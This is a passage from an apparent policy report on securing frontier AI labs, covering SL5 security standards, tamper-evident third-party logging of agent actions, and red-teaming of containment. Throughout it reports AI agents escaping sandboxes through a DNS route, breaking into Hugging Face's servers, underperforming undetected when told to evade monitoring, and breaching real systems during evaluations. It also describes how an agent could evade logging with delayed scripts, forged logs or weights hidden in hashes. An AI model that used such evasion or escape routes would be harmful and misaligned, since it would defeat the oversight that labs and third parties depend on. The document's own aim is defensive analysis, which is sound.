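Detectors would have to be extremely good. Help Net Security cites research showing that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of samples, however large the training set is. If an attack needs N samples and the detector catches a fraction d of them, the attacker has to plant N / (1 − d). If N is 500 and the detector catches 99 percent, the attacker needs 50,000 samples, which is only one in 20,000 documents in a training set of a billion. The draft calls for labs to record which version of the detector screened each item, so they can recheck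 old data when detectors improve. Rechecking may reveal an attack, but by then the model may already have been trained on the data.

### Activating SL5, and SL3 as the nearer step

Six months is enough time to move weights, cut outside connections and bring researchers into the new facility, but not to complete the earlier steps. RAND estimates that SL3 alone takes six to 12 months, so a lab that had prepared only the building for SL5 would probably not reach SL5 in six months.

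The SL5 draft also assumes that a lab will meet most existing high-security requirements, and later versions will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud systems that hold classified data. A contractor who met every requirement in the March draft would therefore still not have delivered SL5.

RAND's SL3 standard is the practical place to start. Its 262 controls come from the same NIST catalogue and cover 31 of the most feasible ways to steal weights. A lab starting from nothing would have to complete about one control every working day to finish in a year, but most labs already have some in place. Although SL3 isn't meant to stop states, much of the work carries over to SL5, and a lab can begin it without waiting for new chips or a new building.

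The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, says the target for activation is three to six months. It expects that, without a change of course, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. That order matters because activation cannot protect weights that someone has already stolen. A lab that waits to activate SL5 until its model is clearly dangerous may have kept the model on a less secure network for months.

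### A datacenter that only runs finished models

In August 2026, RAND proposed a secure inference datacenter, a purpose-built SL5 facility that avoids many of these difficulties because it runs trained models but does not train them. The design divides the facility into isolated parts connected by data diodes, and uses formal proofs for the rules that govern what passes between them.

| | SL5 draft standard | RAND's secure inference datacenter |
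|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models |
| Intended users | Frontier labs | National security, emergency response and pilot projects |
| Software | Changes as research continues, after testing and signing inside the enclave | Fixed |
| Connections | An air-gapped network that may cover several sites | Very limited, with one-way links |
| Readiness | Aims for 2028 or 2029, and depends on future chips | RAND considers existing technology sufficient |

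RAND's claim that someone could build this facility now is plausible, because fixed software is much easier to inspect and verify than research code that changes every day. The claim is consistent with RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet achievable, since the new design covers only one kind of work. But RAND also recommends that developers begin detailed design and prototyping, so the claim rests on the quality of the components rather than on experience with a finished site.

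The restrictions make the design unsuitable for a lab's main datacenter. Researchers could not try new training methods there, and engineers would probably find it harder to fix software flaws or install a model with a different architecture. Like confidential inference, the facility protects only its own copy of the model, not one left on a training network.

The design is still a useful first project for contractors and governments. Nevo recommends small pilots that run models but do not train them, to test equipment and prepare staff before anyone builds at full scale. The pilots could serve government customers in the meantime, and could house a model found to be dangerous only after it was trained. Unlike a research datacenter, a pilot doesn't require a frontier lab to change how it works.

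### Costs and early projects

Nevo estimated in a 2025 essay that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The estimate has no breakdown and doesn't separate the cost of security from the ordinary cost of a very large datacenter. For comparison, Help Net Security puts the cost of the planned Stargate datacenter in the United Arab Emirates at $30 billion. The extra cost of shielding, guards, inspections and slower research is therefore unclear, and a lab can't sensibly compare bids without knowing it.

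Nevo doubts that the market will pay for such facilities. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or corrupts its model, and it falls behind competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. Nevo proposes that the government own the sites and run them with private partners, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The Task Force instead wants labs to have the means to reach SL5 themselves. This would keep the labs in control, but it leaves Nevo's objection about competition largely unanswered unless customers or laws require all the leading labs to make the same investment.

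Work so far includes designs and prototypes. The Task Force plans working prototypes of new security measures and proposals for joint research with agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Contractors are also becoming involved. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July 22–23 workshop lists three talks by SMET.ai, on subjects such as protecting the power and cooling systems of frontier datacenters. A speaker from the University of Bristol described applying the UK's national cybersecurity framework to a leading AI supercomputer. This project involves a real machine, though the framework is not an SL5 standard.

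### Official standards

Contractors have little official guidance for building AI datacenters, and Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that established standards, guidelines and best practices are lacking. Their draft, NIST SP 800-239, was published on July 27, 2026, and was open for comment until September 25. It analyses threats to the computers, storage and networks, and recommends measures such as checking every request and requiring human approval for critical actions. It leaves the site, the building, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to separate work. These areas take the longest to prepare for SL5.

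The think tank FAI had reached a similar conclusion in February. It compared widely used security standards with the needs of a datacenter that trains frontier models for a single company, and found that the standards were not designed for that setting. Many are based on the assumption that the main danger is traffic entering or leaving the site, and that a security device can inspect it. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between accelerators, too fast for such a device to inspect. The standards also provide too little guidance on checkpoints, which let a lab resume an interrupted training run but are portable copies of the model.

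FAI recommends adding requirements for AI to an existing standard, as the SL3 and SL5 documents do. Contractors can then reuse skills and paperwork from government projects, but they would still lack inspection tools that haven't been invented yet.

Speakers at the NIST workshop presented the SL3 and SL5 standards, a framework from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AI705, in which the Task Force adapts the rules for classified buildings to AI. In Europe, the standards body ETSI has published requirements for AI computing platforms, including secure startup and a ban on remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

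The NIST draft is voluntary for private companies. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, Wiley's lawyers expect that parts of the final version may enter federal purchasing rules and private contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. That would give contractors a common specification to bid on and labs a commercial reason to meet it before they suffer an attack.

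## Recording agents' actions in logs kept by a third party

Locked rooms, vetted staff and network limits make it harder for an agent to do something forbidden, but they leave little record of what it did. A lab also needs an audit trail, which is a record of actions in which investigators can detect later changes. Regulators, insurers and companies such as Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents broke into, may also want to see this record. They have good reason not to rely on a log that only the lab controls, so an outside firm can keep the whole log, or just enough information to reveal tampering.

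### Where to record an action

A lab can record an agent's action at any of several points. When an agent runs a script that uploads a file, for example, the harness that links the model to its tools receives the command, and a tool gateway may check it. The operating system then starts the script and opens the file, and a device at the network edge passes the data on.

| Recording point | What a log there captures | What it misses |
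|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompts, replies and the tool calls the model asks for | What a script does once it is running |
| Tool gateway | Each request that passes through, with details such as an email's recipient | Anything the agent does by another route |
| Operating system | Processes, files and connections, whichever program is responsible | Why the agent acted |
| Network edge | Destinations, times and amounts of data | Activity inside the machine, and usually the content of encrypted traffic |

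*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the model's messages with operating-system events. The tool reads the messages on the agent's machine, where they are unencrypted, and links them to events that follow within half a second, come from the agent's own processes or contain the same text. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page made an agent send a password file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model recognised the attack from those 37. The tool slowed three coding jobs by an average of 2.9 percent.

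An agent can evade this kind of matching by delaying its actions. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. The operating system's scheduler starts the script long after the agent has exited, so AgentSight does not connect the script to the agent. AgentLoupe labels every file the agent writes and passes the label to any program that later opens the file. It traced the delayed attack back to the original conversation, and slowed three jobs by 4.5 to 8 percent. The evidence is two case studies, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels attach to the wrong events.

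Both tools run on the agent's own machine, so an agent that took over the kernel could switch them off or feed them false data. A lab therefore needs at least one recording point that the agent cannot reach, even if it captures less detail.

### Why the agent's own log proves little

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness wrote the record of the agent's actions. To test whether such a record can be trusted, the researchers added a tamper-evident log to the coding tool aider and made aider record falsehoods as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and recorded an invented sentence in another 14, and the log passed its integrity check in all 28.

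Records can be wrong without deliberate tampering. Another harness, SWE-agent, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those with several tool calls, and saves neither the replies nor the rejections. Its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in them showed that any were missing.

Reading a record more carefully does little to reveal whether someone has altered it. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to identify the altered ones. One model detected 49 percent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the originals. Another detected 85 percent but wrongly flagged 42 percent of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37 percent.

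### A tamper-evident log, step by step

A tamper-evident log protects entries after the recorder has written them. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. The method relies on a hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 32-byte hashes.

1. The recorder writes an entry and gives it the next number.
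2. It combines the entry with the previous entry's hash and computes a new hash from both.
3. It stores the new hash beside the entry.
4. At regular intervals it lodges the latest hash with an outsider, who notes the time.

For example, a toy hash could multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number of kilobytes the agent sent, and keep the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as its previous hash. An agent makes three uploads of 120, 450 and 80 kB, and the lab lodges the last hash, 110. Someone later changes the second entry to 50 kB.

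| Entry | Original | Hash | Altered | Stored hash if nobody updates it | Hash after recomputing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 kB | 120 | 120 kB | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 450 kB | 290 | 50 kB | 290 | 890 |
| 3 | 80 kB | 110 | 80 kB | 110 | 310 |

If the intruder changes only the entry, an auditor who recomputes its hash gets 890 but finds 290 in the log. If the intruder also recomputes the second and third hashes, the log is consistent again, but it now ends in 310, while the outsider's copy of the final hash is 110. The toy function is easy to cheat, since 1,450 kB would give the same hash as 450 kB, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a match for SHA-256.

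Only an outside copy of the latest hash can expose someone who rewrites an entire hash-chained log, a limit that *aiAuthZ* (2026) acknowledges for the tool gateway it describes. New entries are unprotected until the recorder next sends a hash to the third party. If it does so once an hour, an intruder has up to an hour to rewrite the most recent entries.

### Missing events and false entries

The method cannot detect an event that nobody recorded or an entry that was false from the start. If the recorder had skipped the 450 kB upload, the log would have had two entries and ended in 920. The lab would have lodged that value, and every later check would have passed. If the recorder had originally logged the upload as 50 kB, the lab would have lodged 310, and the checks would also have passed.

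Finding such errors requires a second record, kept by a system the agent does not control. Zhao (2026) illustrates this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* with an invented company that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's signed and chained log contains three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. For another email, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of granting permission.

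Zhao proves that if an agent could break a rule without changing any independent record, no sound check of the records can confirm that it obeyed. A single well-documented violation is still enough to show that it did not. Zhao recommends that an operator state in advance which policy it claims to follow, which actions and dates the claim covers, which records would settle it, and who writes those records.

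Dai and colleagues built and tested such a second record. One logger sat between the harness and the model and copied every message, while another recorded processes and file changes. A program then looked for items in either account that were missing from the other. With its rules fixed in advance, the program detected 64 of 66 alterations. On 84 unaltered records, it raised alerts only for calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped. In an earlier test, it detected 109 of 115 alterations but, with the exemptions chosen beforehand, also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records.

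The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add false entries. It got 35 false entries past the program by repeating genuine sentences from the record. After a one-line repair to a stricter version of the check, all 50 further attempts failed. These results are strong for a simple mechanism, but no task lasted more than seven minutes, and agents in a lab may run for days.

An outside firm can build this kind of logging system without frontier model access. Dai and colleagues used models that anyone can pay to use, and each new log format needed only 15 to 26 lines of rules. The firm still needs the lab to route the agents' traffic through its loggers. For one set of runs, the researchers could also compare the second record with the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls, and the two matched exactly. A lab that runs its own model has no such independent copies, because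 the lab is the provider.

### Tracekit Box

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox, released in October, that makes it hard for an agent to bypass the point where its actions are recorded. Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM without a network card and can reach the outside only through channels that a program on the host controls. A separate program called the signer checks each request against a policy and signs its decision before an operator's command starts, a connection opens, or a changed file reaches the user's project. If the signer stops responding, the sandbox refuses every request. The sandbox also cannot make DNS lookups, the kind of route that one of OpenAI's agents used to reach an outside chatbot.

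A connection to an unlisted site waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. When the job ends, the operator exports the signed records as one file, which anyone can check offline.

The project's 13 end-to-end checks all passed in 28.5 seconds, including the time to download and start the system. In a demonstration run, the signer produced 102 records, including 46 decisions about 7 commands and 39 connections. Automated tests with malformed input found nine faults, which the project has fixed. The most serious could have sent a user's credential to one site while the log, though intact, named another.

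Ghosh acknowledges that no capable agent has tried to get out and that no one has measured how much the system slows an agent down. The record omits what programs do inside the microVM, and for most encrypted connections it includes the destination but not the content. An agent could therefore pass data through an approved site that forwards requests elsewhere.

The tested version of Tracekit Box does not put the log in a third party's custody either. It protects the record from the agent but not from the operator, because the signer has to run on the same host as the sandbox. In every published run, any program under the same user account could have forged records. To address this, Ghosh plans to support a signer on another machine and outside witnesses who countersign the log.

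### Custodians and open standards

Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, sets out what an independent custodian would do. The document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, and comes from a company called VERIDIC. The agent's operator signs a record of each important action, such as a payment or a change to another system. A custodian with no financial interest in the agent adds the record to a log that nobody can edit, and returns a signed receipt. An auditor can then check four things without the operator's help:

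1. The content matches its hash.
2. The hash follows from the previous record's hash.
3. The operator's signature is valid.
4. The record has the next number in the sequence.

Emirdag argues that a missing number would reveal a suppressed record even if an attacker controlled the recorder. That is true if the attacker deletes the record after it gets a number, but an attacker who drops the action earlier would leave no gap. The draft also acknowledges that an operator and custodian who conspire could invent or delete records undetected. A lab could reduce that risk by giving its hashes to several outsiders. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) instead commits hashes to a blockchain at intervals.

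The standards are unsettled. Emirdag's draft was due to expire on October 15, 2026, but the IETF has since published the general architecture it builds on as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025). In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) proposes a competing record format with hash chaining and optional signatures. Zhao points out that another IETF draft requires tamper-evident records, but its minimum fields omit details such as an email's recipient, so a compliant log might not show where an agent sent something.

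Large vendors already sell parts of this. Microsoft's Purview logs interactions with its Copilot assistant, but Microsoft supplies both the assistant and the log. Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger, which the Airlock sandbox uses for its audit trail, is closer to an independently kept log when the agent belongs to another company.

### Log volume and the egress cap

Suppose a lab runs 10,000 agents and each produces ten records of 1 kB every second. That is 100 MB per second, or 8.6 TB a day. If the lab caps outbound traffic so that copying 1 TB of weights would take a year, it can send only about 32 kB per second. It cannot send full logs to the third party at that rate, and it can send hashes only if there are few of them.

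| What the lab sends out | Rate | Compared with a 32 kB/s cap |
|---|---|---|
| Full records | 100 MB/s | About 3,100 times the cap |
| A hash of every record | 3.2 MB/s | 100 times the cap |
| Each agent's latest hash, every second | 320 kB/s | 10 times the cap |
| Each agent's latest hash, every minute | 5.3 kB/s | 17 percent of the cap |
| One hash for all agents, every second | 32 bytes/s | 0.1 percent of the cap |

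To produce one hash for all agents, the recorder hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left. The lab can later prove that a particular record was among a day's 8.6 billion by supplying about 33 intermediate hashes, roughly 1 kB in total. Certificate Transparency, the public system for logging websites' security certificates, already uses this structure at a very large scale.

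Hashes look like random data, so a compromised recorder could send pieces of the weights instead. Leaking 1 TB this way would take about 1,000 years at 32 bytes per second and about six years at 5.3 kB per second, or less if the thief compressed the weights. The lab should therefore count this traffic towards its cap.

An outsider who holds only hashes can prove that the lab changed or deleted a record but cannot restore it. The custodian could instead store the logs themselves on its own hardware inside the lab's network. Six months of these logs would fill about 1.6 petabytes, and a second record written from outside the harness would at least double that if it resembled the one Dai and colleagues kept. The custodian's technicians would also need access to the building, so they would need vetting.

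### Who reads the logs and who can stop a run

People cannot read 100,000 records a second. If software flagged one in a million, it would still raise 8,640 alerts a day, or six a minute. At one minute per alert, six reviewers would have to be on duty at all times. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, and people see only the records it selects.

| Reader | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|
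| Tool gateway or signer | Before the action | Refuse a request |
| Lab's security team | Minutes | Pause or end a run |
| Custodian with full logs | Minutes to days | Whatever its contract with the lab allows |
| Custodian with hashes only | As soon as a hash is late | Raise an alarm |
| Auditor or regulator | Weeks or months | Demand changes or impose penalties |

Reading logs quickly achieves little if the reader has no authority to act on them. OpenAI's responders understood a June 27, 2026 alert within a day but let the run continue. A contract could let the custodian pause a run under specified conditions, such as when a connection appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's. A lab would probably resist giving an outsider control over an expensive training run, because a false alarm could idle thousands of chips. Limiting the power to a single agent or job would reduce the disruption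 from false alarms.

Even an automatic stop takes time. In Tracekit Box, a pause ordered through the signer takes effect within 2 seconds during a job's first minute and within about 15 seconds later in the job. An agent making ten requests a second could make about 150 more in 15 seconds. Requiring the signer's approval before each request avoids the delay, but if an outside firm ran the signer, any failure at that firm would stop the lab's agents.

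### Privacy and secrecy

Full logs can contain customers' personal data, passwords, and the training techniques that a lab most wants to hide. Tools such as AgentSight increase the danger by copying messages unencrypted. A custodian who stores the raw reasoning of an unreleased model also has a form of frontier model access, which this work otherwise does not require.

One remedy, which Emirdag proposes, is to remove sensitive values before signing a record and keep only their hashes. A plain hash hides a long document well, but a short value can be found by guessing. A nine-digit identity number has only a billion possibilities, which a computer can hash within minutes to find the match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this. Tracekit Box does so for some of its records, but Emirdag's format has no field for such a value.

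Deleting personal data could also break the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by computing each hash from a fingerprint of the sensitive content and encrypting the content separately. The operator can then erase the encrypted content and still verify the log.

Even storing only hashes with the third party leaks some information. Emirdag warns that the labels on each record reveal which agent acted, when and how often. A competitor who obtained these labels might learn when a lab had started a large project. If the lab instead sends one combined hash at fixed intervals, it reveals almost nothing.

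### Legal duties to keep logs

The main AI-specific logging duties come from the European Union's AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and organisations that deploy these systems have the same minimum.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. They now start on December 2, 2027, for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The dates are fixed,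 so late technical standards should not cause another delay.

Those standards are nearly finished. In September 2026, Zhao found that the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

The Act will probably do little to improve containment inside a frontier lab. A coding agent that helps with research is not high-risk merely because it is capable, and the Act exempts systems and models built and used solely for scientific research and development, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that Article 12 does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. A company could meet the logging requirement with an ordinary log on its own servers.

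Financial firms face stricter rules that apply whether or not they use AI. Emirdag lists US rules that require some trading records to be kept for three or six years, and EU rules that require five. These firms may become the first regular customers for independent custody of agent logs. A product built for them would need few changes to work in a lab, except that it would have to send much less data outside the lab.

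## Testing defences against attackers as capable as frontier models

Logs record what an agent did, but a lab also needs to know in advance whether a strong model could escape containment. The most direct test is to have an equally capable attacker try, but outside firms usually don't have one.

A model a few months old can be a poor substitute for the latest one. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. It built working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already testing in July, built exploits for 166 with the same harness, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). A tester who relied on Sol to decide which flaws mattered would have dismissed at least 782 that the newer model could exploit. This difference matters directly for containment because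 many sandboxes depend on the Linux kernel.

### What can stand in for a frontier model

| Substitute | What a test can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human red team | Whether experts who know the design can get through, including by deceiving staff or entering buildings | Whether thousands of automated attempts would succeed |
| Public model | Whether an automated attacker can exploit common mistakes | Whether the sandbox or the model's own safeguards stopped the attack |
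| Open-weight model | The same, with fewer refusals and as many runs as the tester can afford | Whether a newer model would succeed |
| Bug bounty | That a flaw exists, if someone reports one | How many skilled people looked, if nobody does |
| Formal proof | That no attacker can break the stated property while the proof's assumptions hold | Attacks outside those assumptions |

Human testers can find flaws that depend on how a whole product works. For example, government specialists at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with OpenAI to identify new vulnerabilities in its agent products, including ChatGPT Agent. But people can't match the amount of work that agents do. If 1,200 agents, roughly the number on the July message board, each ran for one day, they would work 28,800 hours, which would take ten people 18 months at 160 hours a month each. People can instead direct models.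 Experts told CyberScoop (*OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*) that models still needed substantial human guidance to find and exploit flaws, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face had none.

When a defence is tested with a public model, the model's refusals can make the defence look stronger than it is. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. All 50 attempts ended at the first prompt under the ordinary safeguards. With the safeguards for approved penetration testers, no attempts were blocked and the model completed 34. A vendor whose sandbox appeared to hold against a public model may therefore have tested only the model's safeguards. Test reports should count refusals separately from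 failed attacks.

A firm can retrain an open-weight model to refuse less, and nobody can withdraw the model. How much the model's age matters depends on the task. When Amazon researchers got Anthropic's Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists them all. The gap between older and newer models appears to be larger for breaking through sandboxes. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Mythos Preview was the first model to break consistently through the sandboxes in modern browsers and operating systems, while other frontier models failed. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, so this gap may not last.

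Bug bounties pay outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic has a programme on HackerOne, a bounty platform, for ways around Fable 5's safeguards. An unclaimed reward is weak evidence of security, particularly if someone who found a flaw could earn more elsewhere. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that one unpublished flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 (Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). OpenAI's Linux project cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 for each of the 948 flaws, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because buyers pay extra for secrecy. Still, someone with a strong model may be able to find a flaw for far less than the reward needed to interest human experts.

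### Arguing a margin from a weaker attacker

A tester without access to the strongest attacker can try to show that a weaker one fails by a wide margin, but repeating the attack is, alone, a very inefficient way to do this. If the attacker fails in all of N independent attempts, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is below about 3/N, so it takes about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring that limit down to 0.1 percent.

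If a stronger model succeeds 5.7 times as often, the ratio in the Linux test, the upper limit on its success rate is 0.57 percent per attempt. At that rate, 1,200 attempts would almost certainly include a success. To show that the chance of any success in 1,200 attempts is below 1 percent, the tester would need to see the weaker model fail about 2 million times in a row.

Even that would depend on the ratio staying the same, which there is little reason to expect. A weaker model may lack a skill that the attack requires and so fail however often it tries, while the stronger model may succeed on its first attempt.

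A more promising approach is to give the weaker attacker advantages:

- The tester gives it control of one layer and checks whether the next layer holds. For example, an open-weight model could start with full control of its microVM, so the test of the network limits wouldn't depend on whether the model could take over the microVM itself.
- The attacker gets the design, the source code and plenty of time. OpenAI found that the longer its agents worked on hacking tasks, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox, so short tests probably understate the danger.
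- The tester plants flaws of varying difficulty and records which ones the attacker finds. If it misses most of the hard ones, its failure to find any others means little.

A firm could then tell a lab that its attacker found nine of ten planted flaws and no others, and that each remaining layer held after the attacker took over the one before it. This wouldn't prove that the system could contain a frontier model, but it would give the lab much more evidence than a statement that the product had passed a penetration test.

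### Attacking with the lab's own models

In August 2026, OpenAI decided to test its research infrastructure regularly with its own models. According to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the tests will look for weaknesses across software, supporting services and network settings, instead of examining each system separately. OpenAI's existing security teams began the first assessments, and the company aimed to move to continuous attacks by agents. Earlier that month, OpenAI had also increased testing of its security controls because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

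These tests can use an attacking model that outsiders cannot access. OpenAI never intended to release the internal research prototype behind most of the July attack, so no outside firm could have tested a sandbox against it without OpenAI's help. By October the tests had exposed the virtual-machine flaws and the cache signal.

Testing with the lab's own models has weaknesses too. While OpenAI was still developing the programme, an agent in a training run found the DNS route to the internet. A model might also hide flaws that it could use later, just as Astra could underperform without being detected when testers told it to evade monitoring. Planted flaws, human testers and models from other developers each provide a partial check on this. An outside firm could plant the flaws and score the results without using the lab's model, if the lab let it work on the infrastructure.

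The tests can themselves cause an escape. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured its environment (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Anthropic also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). An outside firm that obtains a stronger attacker therefore has to contain it as carefully as the lab would.

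### Early access for selected defenders

Two programmes let outsiders use strong models for security work. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists penetration testing among the expected uses. Two weeks after the launch, CISA, the US government's main civilian cyber defence agency, did not have access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

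In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, subject to its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists safety testers among the priorities for later growth. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers, while OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two.

| Tier | Who can join | Main uses |
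|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware and checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only, after a review that may take weeks | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Existing Glasswing members and a few others that Anthropic reviews with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and other high-risk systems |
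| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to incidents |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research |

A firm that tests containment will probably need one of the tiers that permit simulated attacks. In Anthropic's experiment with Opus 5.5, the safeguards for Defense Access still interrupted 46 of 50 attempts, and the other four succeeded. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of advanced security requests under ordinary safeguards and 2 percent with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95 percent. Most of that difference comes from how often the models refuse requests rather than from their skill.

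The rules also limit what a firm can sell. OpenAI lets Daybreak users test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and forbids them from passing their access on to customers. A sandbox maker could use Daybreak Red to attack its own product. It would need to join a separate partner programme, whose members include the security firms NCC Group and SpecterOps, to use the models in tests for clients. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner keeps control of the model and the client receives the findings.

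The US government has gained influence over who gets the strongest models. Besides reviewing applicants for Anthropic's top tier, it chose which organisations could use GPT-5.6 during the initial preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Foreign companies can still gain access. The Indian software company Data Ingenious announced in November that it had obtained Mythos 5.2 but did not disclose its tier, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026).

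Access of this kind may still be too limited for a thorough test. Independent evaluators told Axios that they sometimes had days instead of weeks to test a model before its release, and often shared one connection with capped usage. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary. This gives an outside firm a reason to be cautious about publishing an embarrassing result.

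### The claim about classified systems

Mythos has also tested US government networks, but accounts of the result differ. At a Senate hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later gave the Associated Press a more limited account, reported in KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had run the tests through Glasswing and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but cautioned that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

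The AP report therefore supports the claim that Mythos found weaknesses in highly secure systems, but not the claim that it broke into nearly all of them. The official spoke anonymously, and the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Without knowing how many systems the model tested or what access it started with, outsiders can't use the result to estimate how a lab's defences would fare.

### When defenders lost access in June 2026

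A firm that tests with someone else's model can lose access without warning. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. On June 12, it received a government order barring foreign nationals from both models, according to the company statement quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

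The government acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' method for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) reports that the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on June 26. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5, which had been available to the public for three days before it was withdrawn, returned on July 1 after 19 days.

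Few defenders could have come to depend on a model in three days, and the order did not affect Anthropic's other models. More than 100 security experts and executives still asked the government to reverse it, warning against taking away strong defensive tools without good reason. They also argued in their letter that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If so, the order achieved little, but defenders could also switch to something else fairly easily.

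Pentera, which sells security testing software, concluded that products should be able to switch models and keep working when one becomes unavailable. The company benefits from customers' doubts about rivals that depend on a single model, but the advice is sound for anyone testing containment. A firm that has promised a lab regular tests should keep an open-weight model as a fallback. It should also run the same baseline attacks whenever it changes models, because otherwise it can't tell whether the defences have improved or the new model is a weaker attacker.

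## Getting a frontier lab to adopt an outside product

A product that passes all its maker's tests still can't protect a frontier lab unless the lab adopts it. The lab has to decide that it needs the product, check the maker, run a trial, connect the product to its own systems and keep it working. It also has to be able to drop the product later.

| Step | Main barrier | What has helped or could help |
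|---|---|---|
| Need | There are few labs, and they can build a lot themselves | An incident, or a demand for independent evidence |
| Security review | The lab has to trust a small, young company | Recognised certificates, published code and vetted staff |
| Trial | The lab keeps its infrastructure secret | Software the lab can test without the maker present |
| Integration | Huge scale, custom systems and delays to research | A measured cost, and managers willing to accept it |
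| Operation | New flaws, and updates that need checking | Fast repairs and infrequent releases |
| Exit | The maker may fail, or a rival may buy it | Access to the source code, and a second supplier |

### Buying or building

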